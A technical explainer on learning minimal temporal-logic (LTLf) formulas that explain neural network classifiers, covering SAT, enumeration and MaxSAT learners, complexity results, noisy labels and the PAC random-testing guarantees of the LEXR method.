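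| Formula | Meaning | *ca* | *cb* | *aa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | the word contains an *a* | true | false | true |
| F b | the word contains a *b* | false | true | false |
| ¬c | the word does not begin with *c* | false | false | true |

Someone who sees only F a may conclude that the network checks for an *a*. The three labelled words are equally consistent with the other two readings, and Neider and Gavran's algorithm does not favour any of the three.

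In LEXR, random testing breaks ties like this one quickly, because the three formulas disagree on many words. But a tie like the one in round 6 of the hand run, between F(a ∧ F b) and (F a) ∧ (F b), can remain after the test, because the two formulas rarely disagree on long random words. The returned formula is therefore one of possibly several explanations. It is minimal in that no shorter formula fits the labelled words, but this is not evidence that the network itself distinguishes words the way the formula does.

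Neider and Gavran's method can also find more than one consistent formula. A user can add a constraint that rules out the combination of labels and edges already found, then run the solver again at the same *n*. Some of the new solutions will be trivial variants, such as (F b) ∧ (F a) for (F a) ∧ (F b). If two solutions differ in meaning, running the network on a word where they disagree shows which is wrong on that word.

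What counts as smallest depends on the vocabulary too. Neider and Gavran applied their learner to the protocol that Apache Zookeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems, uses to elect a leader among several machines. They generated 20 runs in which three machines all chose the same leader and 20 in which they did not. Each run was a sequence of events: machine *j* receives a message from machine *i*, or machine *i* commits to a leader. For the runs that ended in disagreement, the learner returned

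¬recv(2, 1) U comm(1),

which means that machine 1 received no message from machine 2 before it committed. This was exactly the difference between the two sets of runs, and it points to a cause, since a late message was what the machine had missed.

Neider and Gavran had deliberately left each machine's choice of leader out of the events. They explain that the formula would otherwise have stated the obvious, that machine 1 had committed to machine 1 and machine 2 to machine 2. Such a formula can be short and correct without explaining why the machines disagreed.

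### What the search costs

For words *w* of length |w|, the encoding uses on the order of n² + n · Σ|w| variables, and its length grows as n² + n³ · Σ|w|³. The factor n³ arises because the rules for binary operators are repeated for every combination of a node, a left child and a right child. The factor |w|³ comes from U, whose rule involves a position *t*, a later position *t*′ and all the positions between them. Doubling *n* or the length of the words can make the encoding about eight times as long, while doubling the number of words doubles it.

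Most variables describe truth values. For a three-letter alphabet, eight operators, a formula with eight nodes and 100 words of ten symbols, the graph needs 88 x variables and 56 child variables, while the truth values need 8,000 y variables. The hard part for a solver is showing that none of the many possible graphs of a given size fits, since the number of variables alone does not make the problem hard.

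Neider and Gavran tested their learner on 192 samples generated from common specification patterns such as G ¬p ("*p* never occurs"). Each word was random and had ten positions, counting the repeating block once. Each sample also included one proposition unrelated to the pattern. The learner frequently timed out once the combined length of a sample's words passed about 2,000 positions, or roughly 200 words.

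LEXR usually has far fewer words because it adds only counterexamples, and the hand run needed only six words. Formula size then limits the solver more than the number of words does. Roy reports that existing exact learners, which return a formula that fits every label, did not scale beyond formulas of size ten, and that the number of formulas of size *k* grows roughly as 7^k. Some other learners enumerate formulas instead of using a solver, and others use MaxSAT, a variant of SAT, to tolerate some wrong labels.

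### Trading minimality for speed with decision trees

To handle larger samples, Neider and Gavran's second algorithm runs the SAT-based learner on small subsets of the words. It collects short formulas until, for every pair of an accepted and a rejected word, at least one formula is true of the accepted word and false of the rejected one. A standard decision-tree learner then uses the formulas as yes-or-no features to build a tree that classifies all the words correctly.

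For instance, a tree might first check F a and reject the word if it is false, then check G ¬c and accept the word if it is true. This tree is equivalent to (F a) ∧ (G ¬c). In general, each path to an "accept" leaf becomes a conjunction, and the tree becomes the disjunction of these conjunctions.

The authors compared two ways of choosing the subsets. One draws a few accepted and a few rejected words at a time and raises the probability of drawing words that the formulas so far misclassify. The other draws random pairs of an accepted and a rejected word, finds a formula that separates them, and discards every pair that this formula separates. The results over the 192 samples were:

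| Choice of subsets | Subset size | Timeouts | Average time (s) | Average nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted words | 3 | 0 | 21.0 | 3.05 |
| Reweighted words | 6 | 4 | 35.3 | 1.47 |
| Reweighted words | 10 | 8 | 42.7 | 1.20 |
| Random pairs | 3 | 4 | 30.9 | 1.37 |
| Random pairs | 6 | 12 | 48.5 | 1.19 |
| Random pairs | 10 | 21 | 48.1 | 1.06 |

Larger subsets led to smaller trees but more timeouts. With ten random pairs, trees averaged barely more than one node, so the SAT-based learner was solving nearly the whole problem by itself. Neider and Gavran chose reweighted words and subsets of size three as the default because this combination never timed out.

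At the default setting, the formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those of the purely SAT-based learner. About 70% were the same size, but a few were four times as large. The algorithm often found the original pattern as one of its short formulas, which suggests that a few words were enough to identify it. However, these samples came from short formulas, so a short formula always existed, which isn't guaranteed for a network's behaviour.

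Ghosh and Neider kept the slower learner for LEXR because they consider minimal formulas essential for explanation. Minimality also means that if an exact formula exists, LEXR never proposes a formula larger than that, while a learner that combines short formulas into trees could keep proposing larger and larger ones.

### How hard the problem is in theory

The SAT encoding has polynomial length, so finding a smallest formula is not fundamentally harder than SAT. At each step, the solver decides whether a formula of size at most *B* fits the given accepted and rejected words. Several results show that particular versions of this decision problem are also as hard as SAT. These NP-complete versions have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

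Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, proved the first such results, for three restricted sets of operators. For finite words with one symbol per position, *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) extends them. According to the summary by Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, the problem is NP-hard with a fixed alphabet of only three symbols in these cases:

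- the operators include X, ∧ and ∨, and possibly F and G;
- they include F and ∧, or G and ∨, and possibly others from ∧, ∨, F, G and ¬.

With ∨ as the only operator, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

Bordais and colleagues study infinite words that eventually repeat one block forever. Several propositions may hold at the same position, the set of propositions is part of the input, and the bound *B* is written in unary, so it adds *B* to the input's length rather than its number of digits. In this setting, they prove that learning is NP-complete when formulas may use any binary operator, including U, an unlimited number of times, regardless of which unary operators are available.

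The proof for ∨ starts from the hitting set problem, which asks whether some collection of at most *k* numbers contains a member of each of several given sets. Each number becomes a proposition, and each set becomes an accepted word in which exactly its members hold at every position. The only rejected word is one in which no proposition ever holds. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4}, the collection {2, 4} contains a member of each set, and the corresponding formula p2 ∨ p4, of size three, accepts all three words and rejects the word in which none hold. In general, a collection of *k* numbers gives a formula of size 2*k* − 1.

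Conversely, a formula that fits must mention a proposition from every set, since otherwise it would have the same truth value on that set's word and the rejected one. A formula that mentions more than *k* propositions has size at least 2*k* + 1, because it needs at least *k* binary operators to join them. A fitting formula of size at most 2*k* − 1 therefore exists exactly when *k* numbers are enough to hit all the sets. The proof requires that several propositions can hold at the same position, which is why the problem with ∨ alone is hard here but easy when each position holds a single symbol.

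LEXR's version of the problem uses finite words over a fixed alphabet, with one symbol per position, and its formulas may combine X, U and negation. The finite-word results above leave out U, and the result that covers U concerns infinite words and a varying set of propositions. LEXR's version is probably hard, but neither theorem proves it. Switching to automata would not avoid the difficulty, since finding a smallest DFA from examples is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a DFA within a polynomial factor of the smallest size, a known result cited in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*.

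Bordais and colleagues also prove that LTL learning needs only logarithmic memory, and hence polynomial time, if the number of binary operators is capped in advance. Their proof is for infinite words, but they expect the difference from finite words to matter little for complexity. Every proposal in the hand run, including the final (F a) ∧ (F b), has at most one binary operator.

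## Faster searches and contradictory labels

Programs that list formulas in order of size and test each one now find short formulas that fit labelled words faster than SAT solvers do, and they handle much larger samples. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods for learning temporal formulas, explains that solvers rely on general search techniques that are poorly suited to this problem and often become the bottleneck. LEXR, however, needs a learner that returns a smallest formula and works with a list of words that grows in every round.

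### Listing formulas with bit tables

Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*, build formulas from the bottom up, starting with single symbols. The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree. To get the formulas of size *k* + 1, their program applies every unary operator to every formula of size *k*, and every binary operator to every pair of formulas whose sizes add up to *k*. If the program checks every formula in this order, the first one that fits all the labels is as small as possible.

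The program is fast because it never evaluates a formula from scratch. For each formula it stores one bit per position of each example word, which is 1 if the formula is true at that position. These bits are the y variables of the SAT encoding, except that the program computes them directly. Bathie and colleagues call all the bits of one formula its characteristic table. In one of their examples, the accepted words are *aabaa* and *baaa* and the rejected words are *abab* and *aab*. Each of the last four columns below is the characteristic table of one formula:

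| Word | Label | a | X a | G a | F(G a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aabaa* | 1 | 11011 | 10110 | 00011 | 11111 |
| *baaa* | 1 | 0111 | 1110 | 0111 | 1111 |
| *abab* | 0 | 1010 | 0100 | 0000 | 0000 |
| *aab* | 0 | 110 | 100 | 000 | 000 |

A formula fits if its first bit equals the label in every row. X a does not fit *aab*, but F(G a), which is true when the last symbol is *a*, fits all four words.

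The program computes each table from earlier ones with bitwise operations. For X, it shifts every row one place to the left and puts a 0 at the end. Negation flips the bits, and "and" and "or" combine two tables bit by bit. For F, the program spreads each 1 to all positions on its left by combining the row with shifted copies of itself, doubling the shift each time. The row 00000001 becomes 00000011 after a shift by one, 00001111 after a shift by two and 11111111 after a shift by four. Six such steps are enough for a word of 64 symbols. Its row also fits into one machine integer, so the processor can apply X to the whole word in one instruction.

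If two formulas have the same table, the program keeps only the first. F(G a) and G(F a) share a table because they are equivalent on finite words. The formulas b and ¬a differ only where a third symbol occurs, so they share a table here because these examples contain no third symbol. The program can drop ¬a without losing anything because replacing it with b inside a larger formula leaves that formula's table unchanged.

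Merging is very effective on the small samples that LEXR produces. The six words of the hand run have 15 positions, so at most 2^15 = 32,768 different tables exist, however large the formulas become. Each further position doubles that limit. A new counterexample can also separate formulas that the program had merged. For instance, a word that begins with *c* satisfies ¬a but not *b*. An enumerating learner inside LEXR would therefore need to repeat its search, or at least revisit the merged formulas, after each round.

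Valizadeh and colleagues run the enumeration on a graphics processor, which computes many tables in parallel. They aimed to handle at least 1,000 times as many words as earlier learners, and achieved this by giving up the guarantee of a shortest formula in two ways. The check for duplicates is approximate and discards some formulas whose tables are new. If there are too many words, the program splits them, solves the parts and joins the results. For example, if φ₁ separates half of the accepted words from all the rejected ones and φ₂ does the same for the other half, then φ₁ ∨ φ₂ fits the whole sample, though a shorter formula may exist. Valizadeh and colleagues say in their talk slides that exact enumeration solves only small instances. The survey calls the graphics-processor method "perhaps the most scalable one of all".

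### BOLT and Boolean Set Cover

Exhaustive enumeration becomes impractical soon after size eight, because the number of formulas grows exponentially and their tables fill the memory. BOLT, a program by Bathie and colleagues, enumerates formulas with all operators up to size eight. If none of them fits, it combines them using only "and" and "or".

This second stage takes much less computation. Once no temporal operator can follow, only the first bit of each row matters, so BOLT replaces each table with a vector that has one bit per word. Many formulas then become indistinguishable. Across 780 sample tasks, this step alone reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average.

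The remaining problem is called Boolean Set Cover. Each formula stands for the set of example words that satisfy it, and the task is to combine these sets by union and intersection to get exactly the set of accepted words. In the hand run, the accepted words are *ab*, *ccab*, *acb* and *ba*, and the rejected words are *ac* and *cb*. The four accepted words and *ac* satisfy F a, and the four accepted words and *cb* satisfy F b. The intersection of these two sets is the set of accepted words, so (F a) ∧ (F b) is a solution.

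A solution exists exactly when, for every pair of an accepted and a rejected word, some formula is true of the accepted word and false of the rejected one. Neider and Gavran's decision-tree learner collects formulas until it meets the same condition. This condition is easy to check, but finding the smallest combination of formulas is NP-hard, so BOLT approximates. For each size, it keeps only the 100 combinations that classify the most words correctly and builds larger ones from those. If it reaches size 70 without a solution, it splits the sample as the graphics-processor program does.

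Bathie and colleagues assembled 15,595 tasks, with 5, 20 or 100 accepted words, the same choices for rejected words, and word lengths of 16, 32 or 64. They compared BOLT with Scarlet, the best earlier program for ordinary processors, and allowed 60 seconds per task. BOLT was more than 100 times as fast on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were the same size or smaller in 98% of cases. The number of solved tasks varied with the kind of formula:

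| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Nested "until", such as a U (b U c) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| One accepted word, rejected words that differ from it in a few bits | 500 | 3 | 304 |
| Conjunctions such as (F a) ∧ (F b) | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |

BOLT did worse on the conjunctions, which have the same form as the target in the hand run. Bathie and colleagues point out that Scarlet searches a restricted class of formulas that closely matches this family. The graphics-processor program solved 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks it could run, against 10,259 for BOLT. It could not run the other 4,557 because its current version cannot handle words of 64 or more symbols.

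BOLT gains speed by giving up the guarantee of a minimal formula. When Bathie and colleagues switched off its set-cover stage, it either found a minimal formula or ran out of time. With that stage on, its formulas were on average 1% longer than the shortest found by any of the three programs, and 16% longer on the tasks with a single accepted word. The true gap may be larger, because even shorter formulas may exist.

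LEXR needs the guarantee for more than readability, because its termination proof relies on a learner that never proposes a formula larger than an exact explanation. Plain enumeration with exact merging keeps that property and would be a natural replacement for the SAT solver when the formulas are short. BOLT could be used beyond size eight, but the termination proof would no longer apply. These experiments do not measure the speedup, since they include no SAT-based learner and their samples are much larger than a typical list of counterexamples.

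### Asking about words on which two formulas disagree

The learner by Roy and Huang also gets its formulas by enumeration. It keeps every formula that fits the labels so far and queries words on which two of them disagree. To find such a word, the program reads symbols one at a time and rewrites each formula as the condition that the rest of the word must satisfy. For example, after the symbol *c*, a U b becomes ⊥, because neither *a* nor *b* held at that position, while F b remains F b. After a further *b*, F b becomes ⊤. The word *cb* therefore satisfies F b but not a U b, and no shorter word distinguishes them, because the program tries shorter words first. The same word refuted F b in round 3 of the hand run. If the search runs out of new conditions without finding a disagreement, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops one of them without a query.

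Roy and Huang carried out 5,540 runs on 36 target formulas of sizes two to seven. For 20 targets, the learner could ask about any word. The other 16 belonged to small simulated environments, such as a taxi that must pick up a passenger before delivering one, where the learner could ask only about sequences the environment allows. When it compared its proposal with every rival, it needed on average 6.2 queries beyond the initial sample for the unrestricted targets and 2.5 in the environments, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas.

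Comparing the proposal with only three rivals per round was less reliable. Roy and Huang ran the learner five times on each of the 20 unrestricted targets, and it found the target in 64 to 100 of the 100 runs, depending on the order of the rivals. The worst order put the rivals that behaved most like the current proposal first. Many of these were the same formula written differently, so the learner stopped while real alternatives remained.

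Roy and Huang also built a version that finds the rival formulas with a SAT solver. For targets of size seven, it took 22.4 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 seconds for enumeration. With the size limit raised to nine, enumeration took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The SAT version needed 0.6 gigabytes, but only two of its eight runs finished within ten minutes. It had already found the right formula in all eight and spent the remaining time excluding alternatives. Each formula has a separate encoding for every valid numbering of its nodes, and the solver has to rule these out one by one. This comparison overstates what LEXR would gain from dropping the solver, because LEXR's learner needs only one smallest formula per round.

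The simulated teacher in these experiments always answered according to an LTLf formula within the size limit. If no such formula describes a network, further labels will either rule out every stored formula or leave one that happens to agree with the network on the words tried. Using few queries also matters less for a network, which can label thousands of words with little compute, than for the human teachers Roy and Huang have in mind.

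A size limit is necessary even if the network follows some formula. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) points out that no finite set of finite words separates F a from all the formulas a ∨ X a, a ∨ X a ∨ X(X a) and so on. The formula that requires an *a* among the first *n* symbols agrees with F a on every word of at most *n* symbols, so any finite set of words leaves some of these formulas indistinguishable from F a. The formulas grow with *n*, so a size limit excludes all but a few of them. The paper also proves that, for most choices of operators, there are formulas that no finite set of finite words can single out.

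Roy and Huang's learner can also use hints from the teacher, such as "a delivery must follow every pickup". Correct hints that restricted the search saved up to 16% of the queries. With detailed but incorrect hints, the learner found the target in only 58 of the 100 runs on unrestricted targets, even when it compared all rivals. Someone who explains a network would have to base such hints on what the network is supposed to do. For Ghosh and Neider's email network, the hint would have been that no accepted word begins with a digit, which is false of the network.

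### Wrong and contradictory labels

A deterministic network classifies a word the same way every time, so LEXR's labels are correct by definition. This no longer holds if the network's output is partly random, or if the labels come from people or recorded data. A learner that has to fit every label then fails in one of two ways.

If the same word appears with both labels, no formula fits. The SAT encoding then requires y(n, 1, *w*) to be both true and false for every *n*, so the search never ends. If a label is merely wrong, some formula still fits, but it may be longer and misleading. Suppose that the network accepts the words that contain an *a*, and that the learner has *ab* and *ba* with label 1 and *bb* with label 0. It returns F a. Adding *bba* with the wrong label 0 rules out every formula of size two, and the learner may return a ∨ X a, which wrongly requires an *a* among the first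 two symbols.

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) uses a MaxSAT solver to allow a limited share of errors. The solver must satisfy every hard constraint, and it maximizes the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. The constraints that describe a valid formula and its truth values are hard. The label of each word is a soft constraint, and the weights add up to one. The learner starts at formula size *n* = 1 and raises *n* until the satisfied weight reaches 1 − κ, where κ is the share of errors that the user tolerates. It returns a smallest formula that misclassifies at most that share.

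Gaglione and colleagues assume that no word has both labels, but soft constraints can also handle words that do. The formula gets one of the two labels wrong, and the learner can still finish if κ allows that error.

Their experiment used 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 words, generated from common specification patterns, with a limit of 900 seconds per run. They then inverted up to 5% of the labels in each sample and repeated it:

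| Learner | Timeouts, correct labels | Average size | Timeouts, inverted labels | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 36 | 3.76 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |

A few wrong labels made the SAT-based learner fail on most samples, while the MaxSAT learner with κ = 0.1 still solved 108 of the 148. A run that times out yields no formula, so the average sizes cover different samples. Tolerating errors also has a drawback, as the left half of the table shows. When the labels are correct, every misclassification is a real mistake about the system, so the formulas for κ = 0.1 are probably shorter partly because they leave out some of its behaviour.

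The *bba* example shows the same danger on a small scale. With four words and κ = 0.25, the learner returns the formula *a*, which accepts words that begin with *a*. Its only error is on *ba*, which was labelled correctly. The constraints do not identify the wrong label, and only a larger sample can favour F a.

An enumerating learner can tolerate errors more simply. Valizadeh and colleagues note that it only has to accept a formula that classifies enough of the words correctly. It can still merge formulas with the same table, because they make the same errors.

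Even with perfect labels, LEXR discards short formulas that are nearly right. Tolerating some errors does not reliably solve this, because LEXR's list contains only words on which an earlier proposal failed, so the share of errors on that list is a poor estimate of the error on random words. A tolerant learner may also return the formula that the verifier has just refuted, since one more error can still leave the formula's errors below κ. The proofs that the loop ends assume that this never happens.

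### Choosing between accuracy and simplicity

With Gaglione and colleagues' method, the user has to fix κ before seeing how much simpler the explanation could be if it were slightly less accurate. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) computes a range of explanations and lets the user choose. The explanations are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. Each diagram has a score for accuracy on random samples of the network's behaviour and a score for simplicity, which is higher when the diagram leaves nodes unused or uses features that the user prefers. A diagram is Pareto-optimal if no other diagram is better on one score without being worse on the other.

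They encode the search as a MaxSAT problem. Hard constraints describe a valid diagram, and soft constraints favor correct predictions and simplicity. Their algorithm solves a series of such problems to find one diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of scores. Combining the two scores into a single objective would in general miss some of these diagrams.

One of their examples concerns an aircraft that taxis along a runway with the help of a camera. A monitor decides when the aircraft can trust the camera's estimate of its distance from the centreline, and the diagrams explain the monitor. Three of them are:

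| Features in the diagram | Accuracy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Starting position, time of day | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Clouds, time of day, starting position | 0.94 | 0.71 |

In the middle diagram, the monitor treats the camera as reliable at any time of day if the aircraft starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, but only in the morning if it starts between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away. Adding clouds raises accuracy by four points but makes the diagram considerably harder to read.

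The same choice is available for temporal formulas. Gaglione and colleagues prove that, for each *n*, their solver's answer has the smallest error of any formula of size *n*, so keeping every answer instead of stopping at κ gives the best formula of each size. On the six words of the hand run, the best formula of size one is ⊤, with two errors. F a and F b have size two and one error each, sizes three and four bring no improvement, and (F a) ∧ (F b) has size five and no errors. LEXR returns only the last formula, but a user who sees the whole list can decide whether the second condition is worth three more nodes.

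Finding every Pareto-optimal explanation takes a lot of computation. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, instead look for explanations that are optimal only among their neighbours. On their benchmarks, these explanations closely match those from methods with a global guarantee.

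## Random testing and what the PAC guarantee promises

LEXR's guarantee comes entirely from the verifier's random tests, so it would hold even if the learner chose its formulas blindly. Ghosh and Neider took the rule for the size of these tests from *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018), a paper about approximating neural networks with DFAs.

### Why the tests grow from round to round

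In round *i*, the verifier draws

(i · ln 2 − ln δ) / ε

words, rounded up. To see why this is enough, suppose that the learner proposes a formula with an error of ε or more.

1. The formula gives the right verdict on one random word with probability at most 1 − ε.
2. It gives the right verdict on all of *r* independent words with probability at most (1 − ε)^r, which is at most e^(−εr).
3. With the number of words from the rule in place of *r*, this bound becomes e^(−i ln 2 + ln δ), which equals δ/2^i.
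4. The probability that LEXR returns such a formula in any round is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on, a sum that never exceeds δ.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the tests have these sizes:

| Round | Words | Chance that a formula with 5% error passes | Limit δ/2^i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 88 | 1.1% | 1.25% |
| 6 | 144 | 0.062% | 0.078% |
| 10 | 199 | 0.0037% | 0.0049% |

Ten rounds take 1,366 words in total. Ghosh and Neider report about 1,400 words for the problem in the hand run (the network for F a with the region F b), so their runs probably took around ten rounds.

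The tests have to use more words each round because every round gives a bad formula another chance to pass. If the verifier drew 60 words each time, a formula with a 5% error would pass a given test 4.6% of the time. If the learner proposed ten such formulas in a row, the chance that at least one passed would be 38%.

The proof also requires new words in every round. The learner fits each proposal to all earlier counterexamples, so testing the proposal on those words again would reveal nothing.

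Raising accuracy takes many more test words than raising confidence. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the first test from 74 words to 199, while lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.005 raises it from 74 to 738.

### A certified formula can still be wrong

Roy and Huang require that the probability that the test accepts a formula *and* the formula's error exceeds ε be below δ. This is different from saying that at most 5% of accepted formulas are bad.

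Suppose that no LTLf formula comes within 5% of a network's behaviour. Every proposal is then bad, and the verifier accepts a proposal in at most 5% of runs. The other runs continue until they reach the time limit. The guarantee holds even though every formula that LEXR certifies for this network is bad. Someone who receives one certified formula cannot tell whether it comes from such a network, though the formula is more likely to have passed by luck if many proposals failed before it.

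Ghosh and Neider's abstract limits the guarantee to networks that LTL can describe, but their proof does not use this condition. The condition affects only whether the loop ends.

### One test at the end

Roy and Huang's learner runs a single test at the end, drawing *P* new words and checking whether the formula classifies each one as the teacher does. With probability at least 1 − δ, either the formula and the teacher disagree on at least one of these words or the formula's error is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For an error bound of ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 60 words are enough.

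Some published tests use more words than this. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) describes a baseline that checks on random words whether a network ever accepts something that a specification forbids. At the same settings, its formula gives 738 words. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that any observed proportion strays too far from the true one. A test that stops at the first failure only has to handle the case of no failures, and 60 words are enough for that by the simpler argument above.

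LEXR's verifier could also search for counterexamples by any method and run the formal test only when the search finds no more. The number *i* in the rule would then count formal tests instead of proposals, so a run that passes its first formal test would need 74 certifying words however many proposals came before. This would save little time. On the network for F a with the region F b, the verifier took 2.4 of about 13.5 seconds, and the learner took the rest.

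Roy and Huang checked how well their single test catches wrong formulas, using formulas from a quicker version of their learner that sometimes stops too early. When the words could be any sequence, with random lengths averaging five symbols, testing 30 words caught 38 of 44 wrong formulas, and testing 60 caught all 44. In the simulated environments, where each word records a random walk averaging ten steps, testing 60 words caught only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and testing 300 caught 21.

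The test worked as intended in both cases. Roy and Huang used 20,000 random walks to estimate the error of the incorrect formulas it missed, which was at most 0.2%, far below the 5% limit. A random walk through a building or a taxi grid rarely reaches the situations in which these formulas differ from the correct ones, but a user who wants to know the rule in those situations would still get the wrong answer.

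### The choice of test distribution

Since the error depends on the test distribution, a user needs to know which one the verifier uses. Khmelnitsky and colleagues specify a sampler that, before each symbol, stops with probability *p* and otherwise adds a symbol chosen uniformly from the alphabet. Short words are therefore common, long ones are possible, and the average length is 1/*p* − 1.

Ghosh and Neider do not name the distribution in their experiments, but their results give some clues. One counterexample they print has 34 symbols, so the verifier draws some fairly long words. It must also draw words made of a single repeated symbol. For the network that accepts words containing an *a*, with the region G a, LEXR returned G a and not ⊥. Since ⊥ is shorter, the learner would have returned it unless a counterexample such as *a* or *aaa* had ruled it out. The same happened with single-symbol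 regions for three other networks. Such words hardly ever occur among long random words. A distribution over words of varying length, like the one Khmelnitsky and colleagues use, would fit both observations.

That counterexample also suggests that the verifier's words may differ from those used in training. Ghosh and Neider had trained the network to accept words in which a *b* follows every *a*, and it classified all of its 1,200 or so test words correctly. By Roy and Huang's bound, its error rate on words of that kind is probably below 0.25%. At that rate, a test of one or two hundred words would usually find no errors, yet the verifier found a 34-symbol word that contains *ac* and that the network accepts. This may have been luck, or the verifier may have drawn words of a kind that was rare in the training data.

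Khmelnitsky and colleagues consider random testing a poor way to find errors in practice, and argue that the sampling distribution should take into account both the network and the property being checked. Their method learns a DFA that imitates the network, uses a model checker to find words on which the DFA violates the specification, and then runs those words through the network. In their experiments, it found misclassified words faster than random sampling did. LEXR's verifier could use such a search to find counterexamples sooner, but not to certify a formula, because words chosen this way do not follow the test distribution.

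### Regions that random words seldom reach

Ghosh and Neider count errors over all test words, so ⊥ is always acceptable for a region with probability below ε. The guarantee is also weak for somewhat more common regions, because an overall error below ε allows an error of up to ε/q inside a region with probability *q*. With an ε of 0.05, the formula can be wrong on 15% of a region that covers a third of all test words, and on 50% of a region that covers a tenth.

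The region G a shows how strongly this depends on the test distribution. Suppose the alphabet is *a*, *b*, *c* and the network accepts the words that contain only *a*s. The right explanation is G a, and ⊥ is wrong on every word of one or more *a*s. In the last three rows of the table, the sampler works like that of Khmelnitsky and colleagues.

| Length of test words | Error of ⊥ | Acceptable at ε = 0.05 | Chance that ⊥ passes a 74-word test |
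|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 0.0017% | yes | 99.9% |
| 20 on average | 2.2% | yes | 19% |
| 10 on average | 4.0% | yes | 5% |
| 5 on average | 6.4% | no | 0.7% |

If every word has exactly ten symbols, only one in 59,049 consists of *a*s alone, so LEXR would almost certainly report that the network accepts nothing in the region when it in fact accepts everything there. If the length varies and averages ten, ⊥ still meets the formal requirement, but the test refutes it 95% of the time. The chance of drawing a word of only *a*s is then 4.0%, and the one-symbol word *a* accounts for 2.8 percentage points of that.

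This affects how to read some of Ghosh and Neider's results. They trained a network to recognize balanced parentheses and asked about regions where it should reject every word. LEXR returned ⊥ for three such regions, and they conclude that the network passes these sanity checks. But the checks differ in strength. A third of uniformly random words over their three symbols begin with a right parenthesis, so ⊥ is real evidence that the network rejects most of those words. Words made up only of left parentheses are as rare as words made up only of *a*s, so for them ⊥ may only mean that the verifier drew none that the network accepts.

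The procedure in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Mayr, Visca and Yovine, has a similar asymmetry. It approximates the set of words that a network accepts in violation of a requirement. A non-empty answer proves that the network violates the requirement, but an empty one only limits the probability of a violation. With LEXR, too, finding a word in the region that the network accepts proves that such words exist, but an answer of ⊥ does not prove that there are none.

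The problem is worse in pacX, where a formula only has to be correct inside the region. Neider and Ghosh still measure the probability of an error over all inputs, so when the region is rare, every formula meets the error limit, not just ⊥.

### Sampling inside the region

The natural fix is to draw test words from the region itself and require that the formula's error *among those words* be below ε. The same proof applies because it works for any distribution. Roy and Huang likewise note that their bound holds when the test distribution covers only the sequences that an environment permits.

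The simplest way to get such words is to draw from the original distribution and discard everything outside the region. This takes 1/q draws on average for each usable word. For G a and words of ten symbols, a first test of 74 words would take about 4.4 million draws. The network would process only the 74 words that remain, because the region's formula is enough to check whether a word lies in the region.

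A faster sampler builds the words directly. It converts the region into a DFA and counts, for each state, how many continuations of each length end in an accepting state. It then chooses each symbol with probability proportional to these counts. For example, the region F b contains five words of two symbols: *ab*, *ba*, *bb*, *bc* and *cb*. Three of them begin with *b*, so the sampler starts with *b* three times in five, and it never has to discard a word. The main drawback is that the DFA can be very large for a complicated region, though it stays small for regions like those in Ghosh and Neider's experiments.

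The sampler has to vary the length of the words it draws to be useful. Only one ten-symbol word satisfies G a, so a sampler restricted to that length would test the same word 74 times. The formula *a*, which only checks the first symbol, would then pass as easily as G a.

The second concerns the words outside the region, which LEXR's definition requires the formula to reject. Tests inside the region do not check these words. Checking whether the formula accepts any of them does not involve the network, only the formula and the one that defines the region. Comparing the automata of these two formulas gives an exact answer, as Camacho and McIlraith's oracle does for its two formulas. Alternatively, LEXR could drop the requirement, as pacX does, and state the region next to the explanation.

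Sampling inside the region also makes the guarantee stricter, which can make the loop run longer. Most words lie outside the region, and a short formula can no longer pass just by being right about those.

### Runs that stop early

When LEXR reaches its time limit, its last proposal has failed a test, but the number of failures is still informative. Ghosh and Neider adopt a bound that Mayr (2019) derives for this case in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box Explainability*.

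Suppose that *k* of *r* test words refute the formula. The formula is then right about the other r − k words. There are C(r, k) ways to choose r − k words out of *r*, where C(r, k) is the binomial coefficient. If the error is at least ε′, the formula is right about all the words in any one such choice with probability at most e^(−ε′(r − k)). The probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer is therefore at most C(r, k) · e^(−ε′(r − k)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε′ gives

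ε′ = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k).

For three failures among 74 words, C(74, 3) is 64,824 and ε′ is about 0.20 at δ = 0.05. Ghosh and Neider print the formula with r − 1 in the denominator, which matches Mayr's derivation only when *k* is 1. Their version gives 0.19 here, and the gap widens as the number of failures grows.

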